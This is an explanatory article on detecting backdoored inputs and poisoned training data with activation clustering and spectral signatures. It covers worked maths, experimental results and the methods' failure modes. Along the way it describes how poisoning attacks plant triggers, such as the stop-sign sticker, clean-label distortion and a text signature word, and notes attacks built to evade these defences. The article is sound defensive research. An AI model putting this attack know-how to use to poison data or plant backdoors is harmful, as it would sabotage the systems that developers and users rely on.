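# Activation clustering for detecting backdoored inputs and poisoned training data

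## What is a backdoor, and what is the defender looking for?

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a rule that a machine-learning model learns in training and that makes it misbehave whenever its input carries a certain signal, the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally. Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, in which they add doctored examples to the training data and the model learns the rule during ordinary training. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for finding those examples. Activation clustering and related methods use the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes each example. They rely on a doctored example producing different numbers from a genuine one with the same label.

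Attackers can poison training data because few organisations produce all of their own. Chen and colleagues list crowdsourcing, online reviews, tweets and customer records among the usual sources. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that someone with little money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on, including the internet text used to train language models.

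### A stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe the textbook case in *BadNets*. They used a detector that sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the detector on the originals and the copies together. The resulting detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limit signs. On unaltered photographs it averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the altered copies. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

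The yellow square is the trigger. A poisoned example is any training example that the attacker inserted or altered, and all other examples are clean. Stop signs are the source class, the class the poisoned examples really belong to, and speed limit signs are the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to assign. Many attacks take poisoned examples from every class except the target, so that the model assigns any image containing the trigger to the target class.

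The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it, in effect, as the fraction

$$\frac{\#\{x : c(x) \neq t \text{ and } f(x + \text{trigger}) = t\}}{\#\{x : c(x) \neq t\}}$$

where $\#$ counts test inputs $x$, $c(x)$ is the true class of an input, $t$ is the target class, and $f$ is the trained model. The condition $c(x) \neq t$ leaves out inputs that belong to the target class anyway. Not everyone includes it: the formula that Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, give in their survey has no such condition. On a test set with ten equal classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would then score 10%, just for recognising the target class correctly.

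The poison rate is the share of examples that are poisoned, either in the whole training set or within one class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines both rates. They can differ widely. Suppose a training set has ten classes of 5,000 images each, and an attacker adds a trigger to 500 images from outside the target class and relabels them as that class. The attacker has poisoned 1% of the whole set, but 9% of the 5,500 images now in the target class. Activation clustering examines one class at a time, so the rate within the class is the better guide to how hard detection will be. Guo and colleagues also describe an attack on a face-recognition model, with black-framed glasses as the trigger, that succeeded more than 90% of the time with only about 0.01% of the whole training set poisoned.

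The stop sign attack is a dirty-label attack, meaning that the label doesn't match what the picture shows. Dirty-label poisoning is the most common approach, according to the backdoor defence paper *TED-LaST* (2025), but anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake. Turner and colleagues tested how easily a defender could find such pictures. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000, and inspected the images whose labels it rated least probable. About 20 of the top 300 were poisoned, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

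In a clean-label attack, the poisoned picture keeps a correct label. Adding the trigger to pictures from the target class is not very effective on its own, because a model can learn to recognise a bird from its wings and beak without relying on the trigger. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. They therefore distorted the pictures slightly before adding the trigger. A person could still see a bird, but the distortion was meant to make the bird harder for a model to recognise, so that the trigger would be the easiest clue to learn.

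### Why test accuracy does not reveal it

Developers normally test a model on data held back from training. These data contain no triggers because only the attacker knows the trigger, so the test score measures only the behaviour that the attacker took care to preserve.

Cruder sabotage, such as random mislabeling, is easier to notice than a backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two attacks on small image datasets with three simple classifiers. When they gave random wrong labels to 20% of a set of handwritten digits, the accuracy of logistic regression, a basic linear classifier, fell by 7 points. When they instead used 20% of the set to plant a backdoor, with a small white square as the trigger, accuracy fell by a quarter of a point and 98.8% of triggered digits were assigned to the target class. The contrast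 was weaker in some other tests. Random labels lowered the accuracy of a random forest by less than a point, and the backdoor lowered the third classifier's accuracy by 3.3 points on pictures of clothing.

The traffic sign results also include a clue to the backdoor that average accuracy can hide. With the yellow square, accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. These changes might have made a developer suspicious, but noticing them requires an unpoisoned detector for comparison, which a developer with only the poisoned data doesn't have.

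### Activation vectors as points

If the outputs on clean inputs look normal, the next place to look is inside the network. A neural network computes in layers. An image enters as a list of numbers, the brightness of its pixels. Each layer takes the list from the layer before, forms weighted sums, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, which gives a new list. In the notation of Gu and colleagues,

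$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the list that enters layer $i$, the weights $w_i$ and constants $b_i$ come from training, and $\phi$ is the non-linear function. The layers between the input and the final output are hidden layers, and the list $a_i$ is the activation vector of layer $i$ for that input. Papers also call it a representation. The last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, matters most here, because its activation vector feeds the final step that picks a class. In the digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked, this layer produces 512 numbers for each image.

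Two numbers specify a point on a map, three specify a point in a room, and 512 specify a point in a space of 512 dimensions. To find the distance between two points in any of these spaces, we subtract their coordinates pairwise, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so Chen and colleagues compress the vectors before comparing them.

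The final step uses only the activation vector, so two inputs with identical vectors get identical outputs. A small enough change in the vector changes the class scores only a little. But inputs with the same label don't necessarily have nearby vectors. The network outputs "speed limit" whenever that class has the highest score, which can happen in quite different regions of the activation space. A real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker can therefore share a label while their activation vectors lie far apart.

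Chen and colleagues built their method on this possibility. They reasoned that the network classifies a real speed limit sign by its speed limit features, and a doctored stop sign by its stop sign features together with the sticker. Gu and colleagues had already seen something similar in their traffic sign detectors, where three groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the trigger was present.

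### What the attacker controls

Whether the training data contains poisoned examples depends on how the attacker inserted the backdoor. The weakest attacker can only add or alter training examples, and the victim then trains a model on them. Chen and colleagues assume this attacker, as do most studies of activation clustering and related methods.

A stronger attacker controls the training run, for instance because the developer has paid an outside company to train the network. This attacker can change the training settings or the loss function, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) cite several attacks that use this control to make the network produce similar activation vectors for poisoned and clean examples. An attacker who controls only the data has to get that effect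 indirectly, through the choice of examples.

The strongest attacker edits the weights of a finished model. Abbasi and colleagues note that this may leave no clear trace in the training data, so a search through the data can miss the backdoor. Some attackers build the trigger into the structure of the network. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), such a backdoor survives even if the victim resets all the weights and retrains on clean data.

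The stop sign attack doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker was a malicious training company, and in some of their experiments with digits they had to adjust the training settings to make the attack work. But the backdoor came from poisoned data, and Chen and colleagues later reproduced both the digit and stop sign attacks for an attacker who controls only the data.

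In *SCR*, a paper on detecting poisoned examples, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up for a defender facing a data-only attacker. The defender holds all the training data and chooses how to train, but does not know whether any of it is poisoned, how much is poisoned, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. Papers differ on whether the defender also has some examples known to be clean. Yang and colleagues assume 30 per class by default, while Chen and colleagues assume none.

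### Cleaning a dataset and judging a single input

Defenders use activation vectors for two jobs. One is to clean a training set. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the activation vector of every example, removes the suspicious examples and trains again on the rest. This work isn't urgent, and the defender can compare many examples at once. The comparison helps a great deal because an attacker usually needs dozens or hundreds of poisoned examples to plant a backdoor, and examples that share a trigger may have similar activation vectors. A single odd vector could come from an unusual photograph, but two hundred vectors that are odd in the same way are less likely to have a harmless cause.

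The other job is to judge inputs one at a time in a model already in use. The defender may see only one triggered input, has no label to check against the picture, only the model's own prediction, and must decide quickly. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot wait for a slow detector before it reacts to a sign. However, this job does not require access to the training data, so it is still possible when the attacker edited the weights. The defender still needs some record of what normal activation vectors look like.

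### Measuring success

For a cleaned training set, researchers mainly report three figures: the share of the poison the defence removed, the share of clean data it wrongly removed, and the attack success rate of a new model trained on what remains. They call the first two the true positive rate and the false positive rate, or the elimination rate and the sacrifice rate. Most also report the new model's accuracy on clean inputs, since a defence could remove all the poison by deleting the whole training set.

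A small percentage of the clean data can be a large number of examples. If 150 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a defence that discards 4% of the clean images loses about 2,000 of them to remove at most 150 poisoned ones. That loss may be acceptable. In one test by Qi and colleagues, a defence removed 98% of the poisoned images and 4.2% of the clean ones, and the retrained model's accuracy on clean inputs fell only from 91.5% to 91.4%.

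The share of poison removed is a poor guide to whether the backdoor is gone. Qi and colleagues tested the spectral signatures defence against several attacks, each using 150 poisoned images, and averaged the results over three runs. The defence removed 94.4% of the poison from a clean-label attack, leaving about eight poisoned images, but the trigger still worked 40.8% of the time on the retrained model. It removed only 63.5% of the poison from an attack whose invisible trigger differs from image to image, leaving about 55 poisoned images, yet attack success fell to 1.1%. The amount of poison needed to maintain a backdoor evidently varies a lot between attacks, so the attack success rate after retraining matters most to the defender.

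Yang and colleagues report some of the best recent results. They tested their detector on twelve attacks, nine of which they could also run on two harder datasets. On each dataset, it caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. After retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1%.

A defender who judges single inputs does not retrain the model, so the only measures that apply are the share of triggered inputs caught and the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged. False alarms recur for as long as the model is in use, whereas a clean image can be wrongly removed from a training set only once.

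## How does activation clustering find poisoned examples?

Activation clustering, as Chen and colleagues described it in 2018, consists of five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole set, including any poison.
2. Run every training example through the trained network and record its activation vector in the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the vectors by class.
4. Compress each vector to about ten numbers.
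5. Split each class into two groups of nearby points, and test whether one of them is poison.

The defender trains the first network on possibly poisoned data because no other data is available, and doesn't put that network into use until the check is over. Chen and colleagues recorded activations from only the last hidden layer because this gave better detection on handwritten digits than including earlier layers. Early layers respond to simple features of a picture, and they thought these features might only add noise.

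Sorting by class keeps the large differences between classes from hiding the smaller ones within a class. For example, a yield sign and a speed limit sign should have very different activation vectors in any working network. Chen and colleagues describe sorting by label in their text and by the network's prediction in their pseudocode. The two agree for most training examples, since the network has learned to reproduce the labels.

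### Compressing the vectors

Chen and colleagues compressed the vectors with independent component analysis, or ICA. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices:

$$x_1 = a_{11}s_1 + a_{12}s_2, \qquad x_2 = a_{21}s_1 + a_{22}s_2$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the voices, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the recordings, and the weights $a$ depend on where the microphones stand. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights.

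This is possible because a sum of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) than the signals themselves do. ICA therefore searches for the weighted combination of recordings whose values look least like a bell curve, and that combination should be a single voice. In practice, the program first subtracts the average and whitens the data, which means rescaling them to have the same variance in every direction. Then it looks for the least bell-shaped direction, and after that for further directions uncorrelated with those it has already found. One measure of the departure from a bell curve is kurtosis. For a quantity $y$ with mean 0 and variance 1,

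$$\text{kurt}(y) = E\{y^4\} - 3$$

where $E$ stands for the average. A bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. If 15% of the values sit at one point and the other 85% at another, the kurtosis is about 1.8.

Activation clustering treats the neurons of the last hidden layer as the microphones. Nobody knows whether a network contains anything like independent voices, but searching for them is still useful. If a class consists of two well-separated groups, its values along the line joining them form two humps, which is far from a bell curve. Hyvärinen and Oja show a cloud of points in which the least bell-shaped direction reveals two clusters. Principal component analysis (PCA), the more common way to compress data, keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and its first direction completely misses the clusters in that cloud.

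Chen and colleagues found ICA more effective than PCA, though they give no figures for the comparison. They kept ten components, and six or fourteen worked about equally well. Other implementations often differ on this step. For example, BackdoorBench, a software collection for comparing backdoor attacks and defences, uses PCA. A poor result for "activation clustering" in a later paper may therefore not come from the original method.

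### Splitting a class in two

Each example is now a point with ten coordinates. To split a class, Chen and colleagues used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, $k$. According to *Clustering*, a user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, k-means first picks $k$ starting centres, for instance $k$ of the points themselves. It then assigns every point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving.

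For example, suppose the program has to group the numbers 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, with $k = 2$ and starting centres at 1 and 2. The first group initially contains only 1, and the second contains the other four numbers, whose average is 6. With the centres now at 1 and 6, the numbers 2 and 3 are closer to the first centre and switch to its group. The centres then move to 2 and 9.5, no more numbers switch, and the program stops with the groups {1, 2, 3} and {9, 10}.

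Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres,

$$\sum_{i} \min_{j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ are the points and $\mu_j$ the centres. The program can get stuck at a division that no small change improves but that isn't the best one, so users usually run it several times from different starting centres. According to the scikit-learn guide, k-means suits compact groups of similar size and copes badly with long or irregular ones. That is a slightly awkward fit for poison, which is normally the smaller part of its class. Even so, Chen and colleagues got better speed and accuracy from k-means than from the three other clustering algorithms they tried.

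Activation clustering sets $k$ to 2, with one group for clean examples and one for poison. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a rival defence called cluster impurity. It skips the compression step and uses a statistical criterion to choose the number of groups in each class.

### How well the groups matched the poison

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two sets of images and one of text. The first was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied images of each digit, inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and labelled it as the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0. The network learned ten backdoors, one for each digit. When poison made up 10% of each class, activation clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly into poisoned and clean, and accuracy was at least 99.89% in every class.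 Results at 15% and 33% were nearly identical.

High accuracy can be misleading here, since a defender who declared every image clean would be right 90% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which was 99.96% for activation clustering. The F1 score combines the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that are flagged, and it is zero for a defender who flags nothing.

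For comparison, they applied the same compression and clustering to the pixels instead of the activation vectors. The F1 score dropped to 15.8% and accuracy to 58.6%, well below what flagging nothing would achieve. So at this poison rate, the method's success depended on the network's own processing of the images. With 33% poison, however, clustering the pixels reached 90.8% accuracy and an F1 score of 86.4%.

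The second dataset was LISA, a collection of US traffic signs cropped from video shot from a moving car. Chen and colleagues merged the signs into five classes and repeated the stop sign attack. At poison rates of 15% and 33%, activation clustering found every poisoned image and flagged no clean ones. They could not test the method at rates of 10% or less because the poisoning did not produce a working backdoor.

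For text, Chen and colleagues trained a network to classify Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned the training set by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of some positive reviews and labelling them negative. The network then classified positive reviews as negative whenever they ended with the signature. K-means split the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and the smaller group contained all the poisoned reviews and no others. Chen and colleagues call this an initial exploration, and a made-up word is a very conspicuous trigger. On code-writing models, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) found activation clustering largely ineffective against poison without an explicit trigger.

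When a class contains several kinds of genuine or poisoned examples, k-means might separate those kinds from each other instead of separating the poison from the genuine data. To check this, Chen and colleagues merged 7s, 8s and 9s into a single class and poisoned it with altered 4s, 5s and 6s. The method separated the poison from the genuine digits with 99.9% accuracy and an F1 score of 99.68%, the lowest in this series of tests. The researchers also used both stop signs and speed limit signs to poison the class of warning signs, which covers everything from pedestrian crossings to merging lanes. The method made no mistakes on that class.

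These are excellent results, but the conditions were easy. The digit network had four layers, the traffic signs measured 32 by 32 pixels, and poison made up at least a tenth of each target class (slightly less for the reviews). The attacker also did not try to disguise the poison inside the network. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) later named the method's assumption latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate clusters, while every other class forms only one.

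### Deciding whether a group is poison

K-means returns two groups whether or not a class contains poison. Chen and colleagues proposed three tests for telling a poisoned class from a clean one. For example, in one version of the training set, 15% of the images labelled 0 were really 9s with the trigger, while in another version the 0 class was clean.

The most reliable test, which they named exclusionary reclassification, involves removing a suspicious group, training a new network on everything else, and using it to classify the removed examples. A new network that never saw the poisoned 9s has no reason to think they are 0s. The score is

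$$\text{ExRe} = \frac{l}{p}$$

where $l$ is the number of removed examples that the new network assigns to their label and $p$ is the number it assigns to the most common other class. Chen and colleagues recommend treating a group as poison if the score is below 1. For the poisoned class 0, the new network classified 90% of the removed group as 9s and 1% as 0s, a score of 0.01. For the clean class, it classified 96% of the removed images as 0s, and the score was 15.18.

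The last two numbers are slightly inconsistent. If 96% of the images were classified as 0s, no other class can have received more than 4%, so the score should be at least 24. Several other results have the same problem, which Chen and colleagues do not explain. It doesn't affect the verdicts, because scores recalculated from the percentages would fall on the same side of 1.

A test that needs less computation is to compare the sizes of the groups. In these experiments, k-means put more than 99% of the poison in a different group from the clean data, so if 15% of a class is poison, one group should contain about 15% of the class. A clean class more often resembles a single cloud, and the best way to cut a round cloud in two is through the middle. The poisoned class 0 split 85/15 and the clean one 47/53. The defender has to set a size limit in advance, based on how much poison to expect, and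 treat any group below it as poison.

The last test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well a division fits the data. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other points in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the points in the other group. The point's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score of the whole division is the average over all points. In the earlier example with five numbers, the number 3 is on average 1.5 away from 1 and 2 and 6.5 away from 9 and 10, so its score is $(6.5 - 1.5)/6.5$, or about 0.77. A score near 1 means that a point lies far from the other group, a score near 0 that it lies on the border, and a negative score that it would fit better on the other side. The poisoned class 0 scored 0.21 and the clean one 0.08. If the score is high, the defender treats the smaller group as poison, on the assumption that the attacker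 can't poison more than half of a class.

A class's score should be compared with scores for clean data, because high scores are hard to reach in many dimensions. Even 0.21 is poor by the usual rule of thumb, since statisticians tend to call a division weak unless it scores above 0.5. Ideally, Chen and colleagues would have the defender measure clean scores on a trusted dataset. If the defender has no such dataset, they suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

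### Where the tests fail

Chen and colleagues ran all three tests on ten classes, each with and without poison. Class 7+ combines the 7s, 8s and 9s, and "smaller group" gives that group's share of the class.

| Class | ExRe, poisoned | ExRe, clean | Smaller group, poisoned | Smaller group, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.01 | 15.18 | 15% | 47% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
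| Digit 1 | 0 | 8.92 | 15% | 42% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01 | 8.35 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 0.01 | 6.49 | 15% | 44% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0 | 15.47 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 0 | 9.4 | 15% | 37% | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Digits 7+ | 0.01 | 23.74 | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Speed limit signs | 0.13 | 3.54 | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0 | 5.83 | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
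| Negative reviews | 0.01 | 315.5 | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Exclusionary reclassification gets all twenty cases right, with a wide gap between the highest poisoned score (0.13) and the lowest clean score (3.54). Chen and colleagues conclude that it is the best of the three methods, but it requires another round of training, which takes a lot of compute for a large network.

It also relies on the poison being mislabeled. A new network may well assign clean-label poison to its given label, so the group would pass as clean. These experiments used only dirty-label attacks, so they don't show how often this would happen.

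The size test is unreliable when clean classes also split unevenly. The clean 4s and the clean 7+ class both split 70/30, while the poisoned warning signs split 71/29. To classify all three correctly, the defender would have to set the limit between 29% and 30%, which nobody could do without already knowing which classes were poisoned. A lower limit, such as 20%, would avoid false alarms in all ten clean classes but miss the poisoned warning signs.

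Activation clustering can miss all the poison when there is more of it than the size limit allows. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) compressed the vectors with PCA and flagged the smaller group if it held no more than 35% of its class. On small chest X-rays with a white square as the trigger, this found at least 99.5% of the poison on average when 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it found 91.6% of the poison at a rate of 1% and 96.0% at 5%. At 10%, which put the poison over the limit for its class, it found none in any of five runs, although the trigger worked on 97.2% of test images.

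The size test fails at 10% poisoning because neither group is small enough to flag. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so poisoning 10% of the whole set adds 5,000 images to the target class and makes it half poison. At 5%, the poison makes up 2,500 of 7,500 images, or 33%, just below the limit. Poisoning half a class is not very stealthy, but a defender who relied on the size test alone would have passed the dataset as clean.

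Tamang also ran the detector on clean CIFAR-10 images. It flagged nothing in three of five runs, and 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two. Tamang does not explain the pattern, but the two counts are about 35% and 30% of a single class, so the most likely cause is that one clean class split unevenly, as the 4s did in 2018.

The silhouette score is the weakest of the three tests. At a threshold of 0.12, it gets eighteen of the twenty cases right and misses the poisoned 2s and the poisoned warning signs. At 0.10, it would also raise false alarms for three clean classes. Chen and colleagues write that a class always scored higher with poison than without, but the warning signs scored 0.09 in both cases, even though k-means had separated the poison in that class perfectly. This can happen because the score depends on how spread out each group is as well as on the gap between them, and warning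 signs are a very mixed class.

Activation clustering did less well in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which studies triggers that work on networks nobody has poisoned. Sets with and without triggered images had overlapping silhouette scores, and many clean sets scored among the highest. These networks had not learned the trigger from poisoned data, so the result is weaker evidence about the setting Chen and colleagues had in mind, but it suggests that a fixed threshold is risky.

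### Looking at the groups and repairing the network

A defender can inspect a suspicious group directly instead of relying on a score. For images, Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking them and tiling them into a mosaic, or averaging them into a single picture. The mosaic of one suspicious group labelled as speed limit signs clearly shows stop signs with a Post-it note. For film reviews, they used a program that lists the typical words of each group. Among the reviews labelled negative, the larger group had words such as "bad" and "dull", while the smaller had "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature. A defender who then read a few reviews from the smaller group would have found "Best indie of the year, so far", which is clearly positive despite its label.

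Chen and colleagues propose that, after finding the poisoned examples, the defender relabel them with their source class and continue training the existing network on them, which is faster than deleting them and retraining from scratch. For example, a 9 with the trigger that the attacker had labelled 0 is relabelled 9, so the network learns to ignore the trigger.

Before the repair, a digit network trained with 33% poison misclassified 31% to 35% of test images in each class, counting triggered and clean images together. Afterwards, the error was at most 1.6% in any class. The repair took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, whereas training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. If the relabelled examples were a third of the data, the repair needed about a seventeenth as much computation.

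To relabel the poison, the defender needs to know its source class. Exclusionary reclassification usually reveals it, because the new network assigns most of the removed examples to the class they came from. For the poisoned speed limit signs, however, the new network recognised only 45% of the removed group as stop signs and classified none as speed limit signs, so it must have spread the other 55% over the remaining three classes. The group was clearly poison, but a defender would want to look at the pictures before choosing a new label. If the attacker took poison from many classes, no single label is right for the whole group. Chen and colleagues report relabelling only for digits, where each target class had one source.

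IBM, where most of the team worked, released the method in its open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to the current documentation, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison*, k-means is the only clustering algorithm available, and users can compress the vectors with ICA, PCA or one other method. They can flag groups with a quick rule, such as treating the smaller group as poison, and then recheck the flagged groups by exclusionary reclassification. The documentation also includes a warning to keep the defence's limitations in mind. In its announcement of the release, IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, IBM described research on attackers who know about a defence and adapt to it as a key next step.

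## How do spectral signatures expose poison without clustering?

Activation clustering splits every class in two, and the defender must then decide whether the split indicates poisoning. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) describes a method that instead scores each example in a class, deletes the examples with the highest scores, and retrains the network on the rest. The method relies on poisoned examples stretching the class's cloud of activation vectors, so that its longest direction points towards the poison. Tran and colleagues call this trace a spectral signature, after the spectrum of a matrix, which here describes how much the data vary in different directions.

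### Variance in every direction

The variance of a list of numbers is their average squared distance from the mean. For points with several coordinates, the variance depends on the direction we measure along. Take the four points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose mean is (0, 0). Each coordinate has a variance of 5, but the variance is 9 along the diagonal through (3, 3) and 1 along the other diagonal.

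The covariance matrix contains all of this information. For the four points it is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The numbers on the main diagonal are the variances of the two coordinates. The 4 is their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive because the two coordinates tend to rise together. For any unit vector $u$, the variance along $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma u$.

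Singular value decomposition finds the long and short directions of a cloud. The program subtracts the mean from each of the $n$ vectors and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $M$. The decomposition then returns perpendicular directions, called right singular vectors, in order of decreasing variance. Each has a singular value $s$, and the variance along that direction is $s^2/n$. For the four points, the singular values are 6 and 2, so the variances are $6^2/4 = 9$ and $2^2/4 = 1$. Principal component analysis uses the same directions.

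### The algorithm

The defender first trains a network on the whole suspect dataset and records an activation vector $R(x_i)$ for each example. The remaining steps, apart from the last, apply to one class at a time:

1. Subtract the class's average vector $\bar{R}$ from every vector in the class.
2. Find the direction of greatest variance, $v$, by singular value decomposition.
3. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction:

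$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the number of poisoned examples the defender assumes.
5. After doing this for every class, train a new network from scratch on what remains.

The projection is the example's signed distance from the class average along $v$. Squaring it removes the sign, which is arbitrary because the decomposition may return either $v$ or $-v$.

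Tran and colleagues took the vectors from a late layer of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, but not the last hidden layer. They picked this layer because using it removed the most poison on average. A real defender couldn't choose that way without knowing which images were poisoned, but several other late layers also worked.

Simpler scores did not separate poisoned images from clean ones. When Tran and colleagues plotted the lengths of the activation vectors, or their projections onto a random direction, the values for the two groups overlapped heavily. The spectral score also failed when they applied it to the pixels instead of the activation vectors.

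### Why the longest direction points at the poison

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a class is poison, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the clean examples' mean and the poisoned examples' mean. The mean of the whole class lies between them, at a distance of $\varepsilon\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the clean mean and $(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert$ from the poisoned mean. If 10% of the class is poison, the poisoned mean is nine times as far from the class mean as the clean mean is, and its squared distance is 81 times as large.

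These offsets also add to the variance of the class. Let $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance matrices of the clean and the poisoned examples, each measured around its own mean. Around the mean of the whole class, they become $\Sigma_D + \varepsilon^2\Delta\Delta^\top$ and $\Sigma_W + (1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta\Delta^\top$. Weighting the two by their shares of the class gives the covariance of the mixture:

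$$\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The first two terms describe the variation within each group. The third comes from the difference between the groups' means. It adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ along the line that joins the means, and none at right angles to it. If the third term is large enough, the direction of greatest variance runs roughly along that line.

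Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about how large is large enough. Let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Then it is sufficient that

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The means must therefore be about 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poison, 11σ if 5% is, and 15.5σ if 2.5% is. Rarer poison must be farther away because it contributes less to the variance. When the condition holds, some score threshold has less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples below it.

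The proof first shows that $v$ lies close to $\Delta$. The variance along $v$ is at least as large as the variance along $\Delta$, since $v$ is the longest direction. The variety within the groups can supply only $\sigma^2$ of it, so the rest must come from the difference between the means. It follows that

$$(v \cdot \Delta)^2 \;\geq\; \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)} \;\geq\; \tfrac{2}{3}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

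The angle between $v$ and the line joining the means is at most 35 degrees, so projecting the means onto $v$ preserves at least 82% of the distance between them.

The other half of the proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which states that at most $1/k^2$ of any distribution lies more than $k$ standard deviations from its mean. With 10% poison, a margin of 3.16σ ensures that at most 10% of each group falls outside it. The distance of 7.7σ shrinks to 6.3σ after projection, which is just enough for one such margin on each side of the threshold.

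The published proof gives a slightly too favorable result here because it leaves out a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. The score measures distance from the class mean, and the clean examples are themselves a little way from that mean, which narrows the gap between the groups by this factor. Including it raises the requirement at 10% poison from 7.7σ to about 8.6σ, while the figures for 5% and 2.5% still hold. Tran and colleagues say their constants are somewhat arbitrary, and the correction makes little difference when poison is rare.

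If half the class is poison, the class mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is then zero, and clean and poisoned examples get similar scores however far apart the groups are. The lemma therefore assumes that less than half of the class is poison.

This probably explains a failure that Tamang reported without finding a cause. Tamang measured the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned example ranks above a random clean one (0.5 for random guessing). On CIFAR-10, it was 0.934 when 9% of the target class was poison, 0.811 at 33% and 0.545 at 50%. The first drop is mostly due to the measurement. Tamang ranked the images within each class and then pooled all ten classes, so the top-ranked images of the nine clean classes lowered the AUROC. Undoing the pooling gives roughly 0.97, 0.94 and 0.58 for the target class alone, so the ranking was still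 good at 33% poison but close to useless at 50%.

### What the lemma leaves open

Even when the condition holds, the lemma does not guarantee that filtering removes all the poison. In a class with 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, it allows up to 454 clean images to score above the threshold. In the worst case, those clean images would have the highest scores, and a defender who removed the 750 top-scoring images would catch only 296 of the 500 poisoned ones.

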